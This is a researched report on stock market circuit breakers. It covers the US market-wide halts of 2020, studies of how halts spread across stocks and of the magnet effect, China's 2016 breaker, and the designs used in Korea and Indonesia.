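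The Working Group that reached this verdict had a stake in the subject. It consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial. The exchanges were judging a mechanism they had written and run. The trading firms' interest is less obvious, since a halt stops them from earning money. The members and advisers also knew better than most outsiders what had gone wrong. The more serious problem, which a different choice of members could not have solved, is that a market-wide halt stops every US stock at once, so there is no group of stocks that kept trading to compare against.

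*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, an academic study, uses trade-by-trade data and a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. It finds that volatility and the gap between bid and offer increased immediately after the market reopened. Trading volume also rose, with more buying of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. That is a fair reading if halts are meant to bring in buyers, as regulators said in 1988, but if they are meant to calm prices, the immediate result was the opposite. Because every US stock was halted, the comparison group also has to come from another time or place, where the news was different.

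*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a paper published by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry group, is more favourable. It compares conditions before and after the halts for the smallest companies in the S&P 500 and for companies just too small to be in it. The two groups are similar except that index funds hold only the first. The paper finds that returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. According to a webinar summary from the federation, trading costs also fell.

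The two groups of companies behaved much the same, which suggests that index funds didn't make the halts better or worse for the companies they hold. But both groups were halted, so comparing them can't measure the effect of the halt itself. The paper measures that by comparing trading before and after the halt, which is open to the SEC's objection about the normal course of a morning. The same objection may explain why the federation found lower trading costs where the academic study found wider bid-offer gaps. Trading costs are usually highest just after the opening, so almost any later period will show lower costs.

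The federation found that firms that supply bids and offers became more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after single-stock pauses. This finding is more persuasive because it runs against the federation's general conclusion. The difference may reflect the circumstances more than the type of halt, because a market-wide halt follows much worse news than a typical pause in one company. Still, the finding fits the increase in the bid-ask gap in the academic study, and it is one of the few direct comparisons between the two levels of halt.

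The studies indicate that trading in thousands of securities stopped and restarted four times without a breakdown, and that buyers came back. It is still unknown whether prices would have fallen further or recovered sooner without the halts.

### Should the breaker apply at 9:30?

After the first halt, several members of the task force doubted that it made sense to stop the market within five minutes of the opening. They considered switching the breaker on at 9:45, setting a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes, or treating a 7% fall in futures as enough warning and halting shares only at 13%.

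Prices did not fall far enough on any of the three mornings to trigger a halt under the 13% rule, though they might have fallen further if trading had continued. Without the halts, investors would have lost protection only if the halts did some good, and the evidence does not settle whether they did. The case against them is strongest for 16 March, when investors had already had the weekend to think and the halt amounted to a 15-minute delay in the opening.

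The members' doubts faded as the halts continued. They argued that the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day and that serious news might break right at the opening, leaving nobody time to prepare. They also valued a rule that traders now knew. These arguments are sensible, but the task force had adopted a principle that favored keeping the existing rule. It would recommend a change only to correct a fault it had identified, because it feared unintended consequences. Nobody could show that the early halts had helped or hurt, so the rule stayed.

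### Permanent rules and the duty to review them

The NYSE asked the SEC in July 2021 to make the market-wide rules permanent. In September, instead of approving the proposal, the SEC opened proceedings because it included no continuing check on whether the design still suited the market and didn't require the NYSE to take part in tests. The exchange added both in February 2022. The SEC received no public comments and approved the rules on 16 March, two days before the pilot was due to expire. Other exchanges followed with matching rules. NYSE Chicago, for example, filed its version on 30 March (SEC, *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change*, 2022).

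Trading firms required to join the annual test must declare that they could receive the halt and resume messages, or at least tried to, and could send orders afterwards in their usual way. A firm that couldn't process a message must say which one and, if it knows, why. These tests can uncover a broken connection, but they can't show whether buyers will turn up after a real halt.

The Working Group also identified a weakness in how the S&P 500 is calculated. S&P Dow Jones Indices runs the calculation separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London, but no outside organisation calculated the index independently. The group called this a "single point of failure", and S&P said it intended to have a separate organisation calculate the index as well. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), the task force had also recommended a process for a backup reference price.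 The interruption of live index values in May 2024 showed that the concern was reasonable.

The exchanges must now report on every market-wide halt and review the rules after any fall of more than 5%, or when one of them changes how it reopens stocks after a market-wide halt. In 1997 the SEC spoke of reassessing the triggers at least once a year. Because the current duty depends on events, the rules can go unreviewed through a long calm period even as the market changes.

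Another limitation of the 5% test is that the exchanges must report to the SEC only if their review recommends a change. On 4 April 2025, after the US government announced sweeping new tariffs, the S&P 500 closed almost 6% down, about one percentage point short of Level 1 but enough to require a review. The triggers have stayed at 7%, 13% and 20%, but an outsider can't tell whether the exchanges reviewed them carefully and found nothing to change or treated the review as a formality.

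On 20 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 3.7%. *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (Associated Press, 2026) attributes the fall to a group of companies whose very large market values give them an outsized effect on the index. A bigger fall of the same kind could halt trading in every US stock because of trouble in a few. The exchanges don't have to consider that possibility until the index has lost more than 5% in a day, so this fall didn't require a review.

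## Can a halt spread trouble to other stocks or hurry prices towards the next threshold?

Traders who can't sell a halted stock may sell different stocks instead, and this spillover could turn one stock's pause into a wider fall. Others may sell before an expected halt, and this "magnet effect" could carry an index from one market-wide trigger to the next. The evidence for either effect is patchy. The worst case comes from China, where a market-wide breaker was in force for four trading days.

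### How one stopped price affects others

Traders use the price of one stock to judge the worth of others. If shares in one oil company stop trading after a sharp fall, a market maker in another oil company's shares can't tell whether the fall has ended, and will probably bid lower or for fewer shares. Investors who use one stock to hedge the other lose that hedge. ETF market makers had similar trouble in August 2015. Someone who borrowed to buy the halted stock may also get a margin call (a lender's demand for more cash) and can raise the cash only by selling something that still trades.

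A halt can also protect other stocks. Many trading programs change their prices in one stock as soon as another moves, so a senseless trade in one stock can disturb others. Halting the first stock stops it from producing more bad prices for those programs to react to. In *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, a Bank of England working paper, Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018) describe how a halt could either spread trouble or contain it, and try to measure the effect on the London Stock Exchange.

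### Halts and near-halts in London

In July and August 2011 the London exchange halted most stocks when they were about to trade more than 10% from their last auction price. Brugler and colleagues compared 169 of these halts with 135 near-halts, in which a stock came within one percentage point of its limit but didn't reach it in the next 15 minutes. They matched each halt with the five near-halts closest in date and time of day, then measured trading in about 600 other stocks during the 15 minutes after each event.

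Leaving out the halted stock itself was justified because a stock that stays short of its limit for 15 minutes has usually calmed down, so comparing it directly with a halted stock makes halts look harmful. The study showed this with a made-up 7% limit at which the exchange did nothing. Stocks that crossed it were still more volatile afterwards than stocks that just missed it.

Volatility in the other stocks, measured from squared price changes, was about 7% lower after a halt than after a near-halt. The gap between their bid and offer prices was also about 1% smaller, which would reduce an average gap of 1.35% of the share price to about 1.34%.

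Brugler and colleagues describe the drop in volatility as half a standard deviation, but their figures give about 14% of a standard deviation when logarithms are used throughout. They seem to have divided a change in the logarithm of volatility by the standard deviation of volatility itself.

The result is also only just statistically significant, and the second method, a regression, didn't reach the usual 5% level. About two-fifths of the difference in volatility was already present in the 15 minutes before the events, although that earlier difference could easily be chance. Near-halts exclude the times when prices kept running to the limit, so the comparison periods may be a little too calm, which would probably make any calming effect look smaller. The London data therefore give fair evidence that halts didn't disrupt other stocks, and weaker evidence that they calmed them.

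Brugler and Linton had already found in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014) that halts limited the spread of poor trading conditions in falling markets. But they studied the same exchange over the same two months, so their study provides little independent support.

### A different answer from the US

*Intraday Rallies and Crashes* (Cui and Gozluklu, 2016) found that trouble spread from halted stocks to others. The study covers 54 halts in large US companies' stocks between June 2010 and March 2013. The rule then in force, which LULD later replaced, halted a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. For each halt, Cui and Gozluklu looked for stocks that arbitrageurs were likely to trade alongside the halted one. Some had recently moved with it more than general market movements would explain. Others had followed a similar price path for a year,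 which made them candidates for pairs trading, where traders bet that the prices of two similar stocks will converge after drifting apart.

Trading volume in the related stocks jumped by more than 50% just before the halt, and their volatility stayed high during it. Both rose more than in unrelated stocks of similar price and size. The gap between bid and offer widened for the pairs-trading candidates but not for the stocks that had merely moved together.

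Much of this disturbance began before the halt, so the halt can't have caused all of it. Cui and Gozluklu compare the day of a halt with ordinary days, so they measure the combined effect of the price jump and the halt. The London near-halts come closer to isolating the effect of the halt, but that study averages over hundreds of stocks, so a disturbance in a handful closely related to the halted stock would barely change the result. A violent move in one stock may well unsettle closely related stocks even if halting it doesn't unsettle the market as a whole.

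Brugler and colleagues suggest the findings may also disagree because the US halts followed trouble in single companies, while the London ones followed more general volatility. Cui and Gozluklu's data partly support this. The VIX, a measure of the volatility traders expect in the S&P 500, was no higher than usual on the days of the halts they studied. One halt followed an erroneous trade at $99,999.09 in Anadarko Petroleum, whose shares had been trading at $38.64.

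Neither sample covers a market-wide crash, and Brugler and colleagues warn that their result might not hold in one. Of the later studies, Moise's work on the COVID-19 crisis disagrees with them most directly. It linked LULD events in some S&P 500 stocks to jumps in SPY. If that link is causal, trouble could spread from the single-stock level to the market-wide level, because arbitrage would soon carry a jump in SPY into the shares and so into the index.

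### Selling early to avoid being shut in

The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published the standard model of the magnet effect in 1994. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, summarises it. Some traders have to trade for reasons unrelated to the stock's value, such as a need for cash, and can do so in either of two periods. Without a breaker, they split their orders between the periods because small orders move the price less. If a halt might prevent trading in the second period, they bring their second-period orders forward. The extra selling arrives when fewer buyers are available, so the price falls further and a halt becomes more likely.

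Suppose a fund must sell 200,000 shares today, the price is already 3% down, and every 100,000 shares sold at once push it down by another percentage point. If the fund sells half now, the price goes to 4% down, and new buyers have several hours to arrive before it sells the rest. But if trading stops at 5% down, the fund may not be able to sell the rest later. So it sells everything now, which pushes the price to 5% down and triggers the halt.

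Subrahmanyam suggested in 1997 that people with private information might instead trade less aggressively near a threshold. Cui and Gozluklu report that Brogaard and Roshak found signs of this before US single-stock halts in the same years as their own study. A halt rule could therefore slow some traders and hurry others, and we can't tell from theory alone which group matters more.

### Who sells early when nobody is forced to?

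Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, produce a magnet effect without any forced sellers. Their model has one stock, which represents the whole market, and two kinds of investor who disagree about how fast its dividend will grow. Optimists borrow money to buy extra stock. In normal trading the price lies between the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to

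closing threshold = (1 − *α*) × opening price

where *α* is the permitted fall, so *α* is 0.05 for a 5% breaker.

The result follows because optimists can't sell once the market has closed. Any who had borrowed might be unable to repay if bad news followed, so they have to sell enough stock to clear their debts by the time trading stops. Only pessimists can buy this stock, and they will pay only what they think it is worth, so the closing price reflects their view alone, however little money they have. Optimists expect this and start selling as the price nears the threshold, which lowers the price before any closure.

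Suppose optimists value the stock at $100, pessimists value it at $90, and optimists own 90% of the wealth. The price is normally about $99 but has to be $90 at closure, a fall of about $9. If the two groups were equally rich, the normal price would be about $95 and the fall only about $5. This explains the model's odd result that a breaker adds more volatility when pessimists have less of the wealth.

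Near the threshold, each piece of bad news lowers the expected dividend and also makes a closure more likely, so the price moves more than the news alone would justify. The extra volatility is greater early in the day, when a closure would last longer. The breaker hardly changes the chance of reaching the threshold when the price is far away. It raises that chance as the price gets closer, until the price is so close that it would almost certainly reach the threshold anyway.

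Chen, Petukhov and Wang deliberately left panic, mistaken orders and missing information out of their model, so its circuit breaker can do little good. Trading in the model also stops for the rest of the day, as in a US Level 3 halt. An investor who can trade again in 15 minutes has much less reason to pay off every debt before the halt.

In the final version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey describes the test in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. As the market came closer to a breaker, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume rose and large downward moves became more likely.

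These findings fit the model, but a market near its breaker has usually just fallen a long way, and such markets tend to be volatile with or without a breaker. Data from close to the threshold are also very limited. The MWCB Working Group found only five days between the start of LULD in 2013 and early 2021 on which the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more, all of them between 9 and 18 March 2020.

### China's four-day breaker

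China introduced a market-wide breaker on 1 January 2016, after its main index of large companies, the CSI 300, had fallen 45% in three months of 2015. A 5% move in the index, up or down, would stop trading for 15 minutes. A 7% move would close the market for the day, as would a 5% move after 2:45 p.m.

The country already had a single-stock rule. No share could trade more than 10% above or below its previous close, though trading could continue at the limit. The exchanges decided to keep this rule, which left little room for a market-wide one. If no stock can fall more than 10%, the index can't either. Even a 7% fall in the index requires many stocks to be at or near their limits. For example, if stocks with half the index's weight are down 10%, the rest must be down 4% on average.

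Mondo Visione's *Relevant Regulations Of Shanghai Stock Exchange, Shenzhen Stock Exchange* (2015), a statement of the exchanges' reasoning, says the exchanges received 4,861 comments on the draft rules. Some investors warned that the thresholds were too low and so close together that the second could be hit soon after the first. They suggested a single threshold, a higher one of 6% to 8%, or a wider gap. Others wanted to relax or abolish the price limits on individual stocks instead.

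The exchanges shortened the first halt from the planned 30 minutes but kept the 5% and 7% thresholds. They replied that the 10% price limit on individual stocks gave them "limited options", and that risk controls for settlement and borrowing depended on it. They had chosen the thresholds after studying 11 years of past prices and expected the index to reach 7% only rarely.

The index fell through both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later. Jian and colleagues report the trigger times, and the restart times in the table are calculated from them.

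| Date | 5% halt | Trading restarts | 7% closure | Trading between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2016 | 1:12 p.m. | 1:27 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. | About 6 minutes |
| 7 January 2016 | 9:42 a.m. | 9:57 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. | About 1 minute |

The second trigger came 21 minutes after the first on 4 January and 16 minutes after it on 7 January, including a 15-minute halt each time. The Chinese stock market traded for only about 13 minutes on 7 January. By then prices were 12% below their end-December level in Shanghai and 15% below in Shenzhen, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Notice Of Suspending Implementation Of Circuit Breaker Mechanism For Index* (2016) suspended the rule from 8 January.

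Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes a spokesman for the securities regulator, who said the breaker wasn't the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. That seems fair. The magnet effect can't easily explain why the index was falling, but it plausibly explains why the last two percentage points of the fall came so quickly. People who had just sat through one halt knew that another small fall would stop them trading until the next day. The US seems to have had a milder magnet effect before its early close in October 1997.

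The exchanges' use of past prices added to the problem. Chen, Petukhov and Wang warn that data from a period without a breaker will understate how often a new one triggers, because traders will behave differently once it exists. A 7% fall may well have been rare in China before it triggered a halt.

### What changed near the Chinese triggers?

Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index approached a trigger, sudden jumps in price became more likely, especially downward ones. The price became no more likely to fall from one moment to the next, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. In a comparison period when the breaker wasn't in force, distance from the same levels didn't predict jumps.

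This doesn't contradict the rise in volatility that Chen and colleagues predict, because Jian and colleagues removed jumps from their measure of ordinary volatility. They also found that traders became more eager to trade near a trigger, while the supply of waiting orders barely changed. Urgent selling into the same number of bids would produce sudden drops. The study's main weakness is that the breaker operated on only four days and triggered on two, so something else about those days could explain part of the result.

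Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found a magnet effect in China for both the index breaker and stocks' own upper limits. The pull towards a stock's upper limit was stronger when a market-wide halt was more likely. On one measure, it was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of its threshold.

A falling index could hurry some stocks upwards because buyers of the few rising stocks knew that the stock might reach its limit or the whole market might close before they could trade. The sixfold figure comes from a small group of stocks that hit their upper limits during the collapse, so it's a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. It also isn't direct evidence that the index breaker pushed falling stocks towards their lower limits, which would have been the more dangerous interaction.

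Trouble may also have spread between classes of Chinese shares. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a more recent study, examines spillovers between A shares, which trade in yuan, and B shares, which trade in foreign currencies. It concludes that the halts delayed price discovery and increased volatility.

### Does 7% attract the S&P 500?

The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13% in the US. It argued that the index kept falling after each Level 1 halt in March 2020, so prices had settled at levels that had little to do with the triggers.

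This argument is weak. The magnet effect concerns how fast prices approach a threshold, and selling can easily continue after they pass it. China's index also kept falling after its 5% halt, yet many people treat that episode as the clearest example of the effect.

The near miss on 11 March 2020 is better evidence: the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and turned back less than one percentage point short of Level 1. The index also stopped less than a percentage point short of Level 2 on 16 March, but that case is less useful because the low may well have come after 3:25 p.m., when Level 2 no longer applied and traders had no reason to rush to trade before a halt.

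The four halts offer little other evidence. Three came so early in the morning that there was almost no time for a rush to sell beforehand. The slower fall on 18 March would be the best one to study, but the Working Group didn't base its conclusion on any measurement of whether selling sped up as the index neared a 7% fall. Hui Chen, who co-developed the MIT model, told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as the index neared its trigger that month.

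The length of the halt may explain much of the difference between the two countries. After a Level 1 halt, a US investor can usually trade again soon, and the market closes for the day only if the index falls another 13 percentage points. In China, a further fall of only two points closed the market for the day, so the closest US equivalent to China's 7% threshold is Level 3. The Working Group drew no conclusion about Level 3 because the index has never come near a 20% fall under the current rules.

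US single-stock bands should also exert a weaker pull than China's stock limits, which stay in the same place all day.

### The proposal for a 10% trigger

In 2016 a subcommittee of the SEC's Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee, a group of industry and academic experts, recommended widening Level 1 from 7% to about 10%. It saw China's experience as a warning that a breaker could act as "a magnet rather than a cushion". In notes from a committee meeting, FindKnowDo (2016) reports that the subcommittee also wanted the SEC to consider using futures prices. The full committee approved the recommendation unanimously that November, according to the SEC's *Minutes of November 29, 2016 Meeting* (2016). The committee could only advise, and Level 1 stayed at 7%.

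A 10% trigger would have halted trading on only one of the four days in March 2020, if prices had fallen just as far without the earlier halts. It wouldn't have halted trading on 6 May 2010 or 24 August 2015. Whether this favours the proposal depends on whether halts on those days would have helped.

The wider trigger would also have cut the gap between the first two levels from six percentage points to three, unless the SEC had raised Level 2 as well. Three points is close to the Chinese spacing that had prompted the proposal. But Level 2 halts trading for only 15 minutes, so it should frighten sellers less than a closure would.

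In a sudden general fall, the single-stock bands would have operated alone for longer with a 10% market-wide trigger than with a 7% one. The first reopening auctions could go no lower than 9.75% down, so the index could fall 7% in them but not 10%. Reaching 10% would have required further falls in ordinary trading or a second round of pauses.

James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, supported the change on the condition that the 10% be measured from the day's opening price (Angel 2016, *Comments to the SEC Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee*). Measuring from the open would probably have prevented the three early halts in March 2020, since most of each fall had happened overnight. It would also have made the trigger depend on a price that can be hard to determine, as the late openings of August 2015 had shown.

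The Working Group rejected the 10% trigger in 2021. One of its members, who had also sat on the subcommittee that proposed the trigger, now agreed that the change was unnecessary. The March 2020 halts provide little evidence about a rush to sell, so they seem too weak a basis for this change of mind. The case for 10% was no stronger, since it relied heavily on a Chinese rule whose threshold for closing the market was much closer to its first halt.

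Chen advises setting the threshold according to how much a market normally moves. He would give China a wider threshold than the US, but China's 10% limits on individual stocks made that almost impossible. He also doubts that a breaker should depend on price alone, and suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading. They could start with the order book, though bids can disappear so quickly that a breaker based on them might trigger by mistake.

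### Simulated traders

Researchers can replay the same crash under two sets of rules in a simulation, but not in a real market. In *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, Mizuta and Yagi (2023) simulated a market with 1,000 traders and one stock. Each trader combines an estimate of the stock's value with recent price trends and some random variation. Partway through, the researchers turn some orders into mistaken sales, and the falling price sets off stop-loss orders.

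They tested a price limit, which moved any order outside a permitted range to the edge of that range, and a halt, which stopped all orders for a time. The stock's true value was 10,000 throughout. When the rules were too loose to have any effect, the price fell by about 2,050. When the range was 100 either side of the price 10,000 steps earlier, the price fell by 315 under either rule.

The halt worked better when the range moved quickly. With a range of 20 around the price 2,000 steps earlier, the price fell by 302 under the limit and by 207 under the halt. Sell orders piled up at the lower limit, and the limit moved down before the traders cancelled them. More sell orders then gathered at each new limit, and buyers had to fill the orders at all these prices before the price could recover. When the researchers cancelled orders outside the range instead of moving them to its edge, the price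 limit did almost as well as the halt in this case.

Sell orders can collect at LULD's lower band in the same way, which is another reason to follow the band with a pause and an auction. But the simulation was biased in favour of the halt, because the mistaken orders were due to end at a fixed time and the halt used up some of the time they had left to trade. The stock's true value also never changed, so stopping a fall was always right. Mizuta and Yagi restrict their conclusion to erroneous orders in individual stocks.

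Their simulation has only one stock, so it can't include an index or show spillovers between stocks. It also can't produce the magnet effect, because its traders don't anticipate halts. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) simulates the approach to a threshold, using nine market-wide breaker events in six countries in March 2020. To test stock-level and market-wide halts together, a simulation would need many stocks with their own bands, an index calculated from their last prices, and traders who anticipate both kinds of halt.

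## How have exchanges outside the United States arranged the two levels?

South Korea, India and Indonesia all stop their stock markets when an index moves too far, as the US does. They differ from the US mainly in limiting how far most stocks can move in one day. The European Union has no common market-wide breaker, and each exchange decides when to stop trading in individual stocks.

| | South Korea (KOSPI market) | India | Indonesia | European Union |
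|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock halt or band | Two-minute auction after a move of 3% or 6% from the last trade, or 10% from the last auction | 10% band that can widen, for stocks with derivatives | None besides the daily limit | Halt or price range chosen by each exchange |
| Daily limit for a stock | 30% up or down | Up to 20% either way, for stocks without derivatives | 15% down, for most stocks | No common limit |
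| Index triggers | Falls of 8%, 15% and 20% | Rises or falls of 10%, 15% and 20% | Falls of more than 8%, 15% and 20% | No common trigger |
| Length of market-wide halt | 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction; rest of the day at 20% | From 15 minutes to the rest of the day, by trigger and time | 30 minutes at 8% and at 15%; up to the rest of the day at 20% | None |
| Time of day | No 8% or 15% halt after 2:50 p.m. | No 10% halt from 2:30 p.m.; a 15% move from 2:00 p.m. closes the market | Falls within one trading day | Set by each exchange |

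Unlike a halt, a daily limit lets trading continue at the limit price. But if a stock's value has dropped by more than the limit, there will be plenty of sellers and hardly any buyers until the next day, when the limit moves with the new closing price. *How Circuit Breakers on Nifty and Sensex Work*, a guide from the Indian broker Upstox, describes investors who were trapped for close to a week. LULD avoids this problem because a Trading Pause ends in an auction that can set a price outside the band.

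### South Korea's middle layer

When a single stock's price moves too far, the Korea Exchange replaces ordinary trading in it with a two-minute auction, called a volatility interruption. One test starts an auction when a new price would differ from the last trade by at least 3% for members of the KOSPI 200, an index of large companies, or 6% for most other stocks. If a large company's shares last traded at 100,000 won, an order that would trade at 97,000 won starts an auction. This test catches mistaken orders and sudden shortages of buyers or sellers. A second test catches prices that drift a long way in small steps. It starts an auction when the price moves 10% from the price set in the stock's last auction, which is usually that morning's opening auction.

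IANS's *KOSPI volatility interruptions hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports 29,357 interruptions on KOSPI, Korea's main board, in the first half of 2026. That is about 240 per trading day, compared with 43 Trading Pauses a day in the whole US market in 2025. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the Korean thresholds are tighter and the halts shorter. The number of interruptions also depends on how many orders are waiting. When the exchange opened an after-market session in September 2026 with the same thresholds, 김 (2026), in *KRX 애프터마켓 첫날 VI 1112회 발동*, reports 1,112 interruptions on the first day, about three times the number in the regular session, although prices moved less.

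Korea has a third safeguard, called the sidecar, between the single-stock and market-wide levels. It restricts program trading, in which computers send orders for many stocks at once, often in response to a move in index futures. On the KOSPI market, a sidecar starts when KOSPI 200 futures have been at least 5% above or below the previous close for one minute. The exchange then suspends program orders in the direction of the move for five minutes. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that individual investors' ordinary orders and futures trading continue. Digital Today reports that a sidecar can start only once a day, and never in the first five minutes of the session. The US introduced a similar rule in 1988 and dropped it in 1999.

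Korea's market-wide breaker triggers when the market falls by 8%, 15% or 20% and the fall lasts for one minute. Korea Exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market* explains that investors can cancel old orders but can't send new ones during the 8% and 15% halts. After 20 minutes, the exchange collects new orders in a 10-minute auction, so ordinary trading stops for half an hour. Trading in the linked futures and options stops too. The Korea Exchange runs both the stock and derivatives markets, so it doesn't need the conference call that CME relied on in March 2020.

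The second and third triggers also require the index to fall 1% below its value at the start of the previous halt, so a single fall can't stop the market twice. For example, if the market opens 15.5% down on bad overnight news, the 8% rule halts it. If trading then resumes at the same prices, the index is already past the 15% trigger, but a second halt can't start until the index is down about 16.3%.

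Under the Korean rules, a market-wide halt takes priority over a single-stock volatility interruption and cancels any in progress, so a stock in the middle of its two-minute auction is halted with the rest of the market.

The Korean thresholds fit together better than the US ones in a sudden general fall. Most large US stocks reach their bands at 5% down, which can hold the S&P 500 above its 7% trigger. Korean stocks can fall 10% from their opening price before the second test stops them, so the index can pass its 8% trigger first. If the stocks get stuck at 10% down, the index stays below the trigger and the breaker still halts the market after a minute. This advantage disappears when prices open higher. If every stock opens 3% up and then falls 10% from there, the index gets stuck 7.3% below the previous close, and the interruptions would delay a market-wide halt by about two minutes. The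 3% test could also stop a stock earlier, but only if its price jumped that far between consecutive trades.

### When the sidecar comes first, and when it can't

On 5 August 2024, fears of a US recession sent Korean shares sharply lower. *Sidecar trading halt triggered on Kospi 200 Futures after 5% fall* (Shin) reports that a sidecar started at 11 a.m., when the futures were down 5.08%. Shares kept falling, and that afternoon the 8% breaker halted both the KOSPI market and KOSDAQ, the board for smaller and technology companies (Lee, *Black Monday Strikes*, 2024). These were the first halts of either kind in more than four years, according to KED Global's *South Korean stock market crashes; more falls seen ahead* (2024).

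These halts became far more frequent in 2026. On 9 March a sidecar again came first, and the breaker followed at 10:31 a.m. with the index down 8.11%, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues circuit breaker on KOSPI trading over market volatility* (2026). On 29 July the sidecar started at 10:55 a.m. and the breaker at 12:32 p.m., according to Money Today's *Sidecar (futures market circuit breaker) and circuit breaker triggered 83 times* (2026). The sidecar's five-minute restriction on program orders had ended more than an hour and a half before the breaker started, so it can have had little effect on the later part of the fall.

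On 6 November the order was reversed, and the market-wide breaker triggered before the sidecar. US technology shares had dropped overnight, and the KOSPI market halted at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after opening, which is too early for the sidecar to act. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) gives 9:34 a.m. as the time of the sidecar. The 20-minute halt and 10-minute auction would have ended at about 9:33, and the futures had to be down 5% for one minute, so the sidecar seems to have started almost as soon as it could.

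A sidecar at that point might still have kept some basket selling out of a fragile market. But if program traders were a large part of the selling at the opening, the restriction came after it was most needed. The five-minute delay gives futures and share prices a little time to settle each morning, but it also means the wider safeguard is available before the narrower one.

Critics quoted by Lee (2026) say that sidecars let orders build up and flood in afterwards, and that investors may hurry to trade before one starts. Lee also reports that falls have often continued until the market-wide breaker stopped them. Still, sidecars have been far more common than market-wide halts. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counts 49 KOSPI sidecars up to late September, while The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) calls the November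 halt the tenth of the year. That figure must cover KOSPI alone, because Money Today had already counted 13 halts on the two boards by the end of July.

So at most nine of the 49 sidecars can have come before a market-wide halt on the same day. That doesn't prove sidecars worked in the other 40 cases, because some followed rising prices and many 5% falls would have stopped short of 8% anyway.

The fixed percentages have also become smaller relative to normal daily volatility. Money Today reports that average daily volatility was about 1% in 2025, 2.88% in the first seven months of 2026 and 4.43% in July. An 8% fall was eight times the average in 2025, but less than twice the average that July. Market-wide halts or sidecars occurred on 16 of the month's first 21 trading days. At that rate, traders have to plan for halts as a normal part of the day, and they learn little from a halt that they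 didn't already know from the price. The alternative, widening the triggers as markets become more volatile, would weaken the protection in the months when people want it most.

Another difficulty is that a few companies dominate the index. Financial News' *Sidecars Are Part of Daily Life* (2026) reports that large semiconductor stocks make up nearly half of KOSPI's value. If half of the index falls 11%, the other half has to fall only 5% to trigger a market-wide halt. Around the time of the November halt, Samsung Electronics was down 9.98%, SK hynix 11.71% and the KOSPI index 8.55%. If the two companies' falls are typical of the chip stocks, the rest of the market was down about 6%, which was still a broad fall but would not have halted trading on its own. KOSDAQ was down 6.79% and stayed open because the exchange applies the breaker to each board separately.

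### Indonesia's two unreachable triggers

Indonesia changed both levels at once. Its stock market reopened on 8 April 2025 after an 11-day holiday, during which other markets had dropped sharply. According to The Star's *Jakarta stocks dive, triggering a trading pause* (2025), the exchange raised the first index trigger from 5% to 8% and the second from 10% to 15%. It also cut the most a stock could fall in a day to 15%, from as much as 35% for lower-priced shares. The exchange calls this daily limit auto-rejection because its system rejects any order outside it. According to the exchange's announcement, *IDX Adjusted Rules on Lower Limit of Auto Rejection* (carried by ASEAN Exchanges, 2025), the aim of both changes was orderly, fair and efficient trading.

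The combination has an odd consequence. An index's percentage fall is the average of its members' falls, weighted by their size. If *w* is a stock's share of the index, *f* is its percentage fall and *L* is the most that any stock can fall in a day, then

index fall = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ ≤ *L* × (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) = *L*

because the shares add up to 1. An index can't fall further than the worst of its members, so a trigger above *L* can never fire. With a 15% limit on every stock, Indonesia's 20% trigger is out of reach. The second trigger is out of reach as well, since it requires a fall of more than 15%.

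The proof requires the exchange to measure both falls from the same price and the limit to cover every stock in the index. The first condition appears to hold. Investortrust's *IHSG Plunges 9.19% at Opening, Triggers Immediate Trading Halt* (2025) reports that trading halted at the opening on the day the new 8% rule took effect, so the exchange must count overnight falls from the previous close.

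The second condition may not hold completely. Infobanknews' *IDX Revises Lower Auto Rejection Limit Rules and Trading Halt Provisions* (2025) lists the Main, Development and New Economy boards as those with the 15% limit. The composite index could therefore include some stocks from other boards, but they would need implausibly large losses to bring the index down 20%. If every stock on the three listed boards fell 15%, the other stocks would have to make up almost 6% of the index and lose all of their value, or make up a quarter of it and lose 35%. The 15% trigger could in theory fire with a much smaller contribution from those stocks, but only on a day when nearly every other share had hit its limit.

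The first trigger can still be reached, because it requires the average stock, weighted by size, to fall a little more than halfway to its limit. Stocks at their limits make it harder to reach, as paused stocks do in the US. If shares with 30% of the index's weight are stuck 15% down, the rest must fall 5% on average for the index to fall 8%, even if the stuck shares are worth far less than their limit price.

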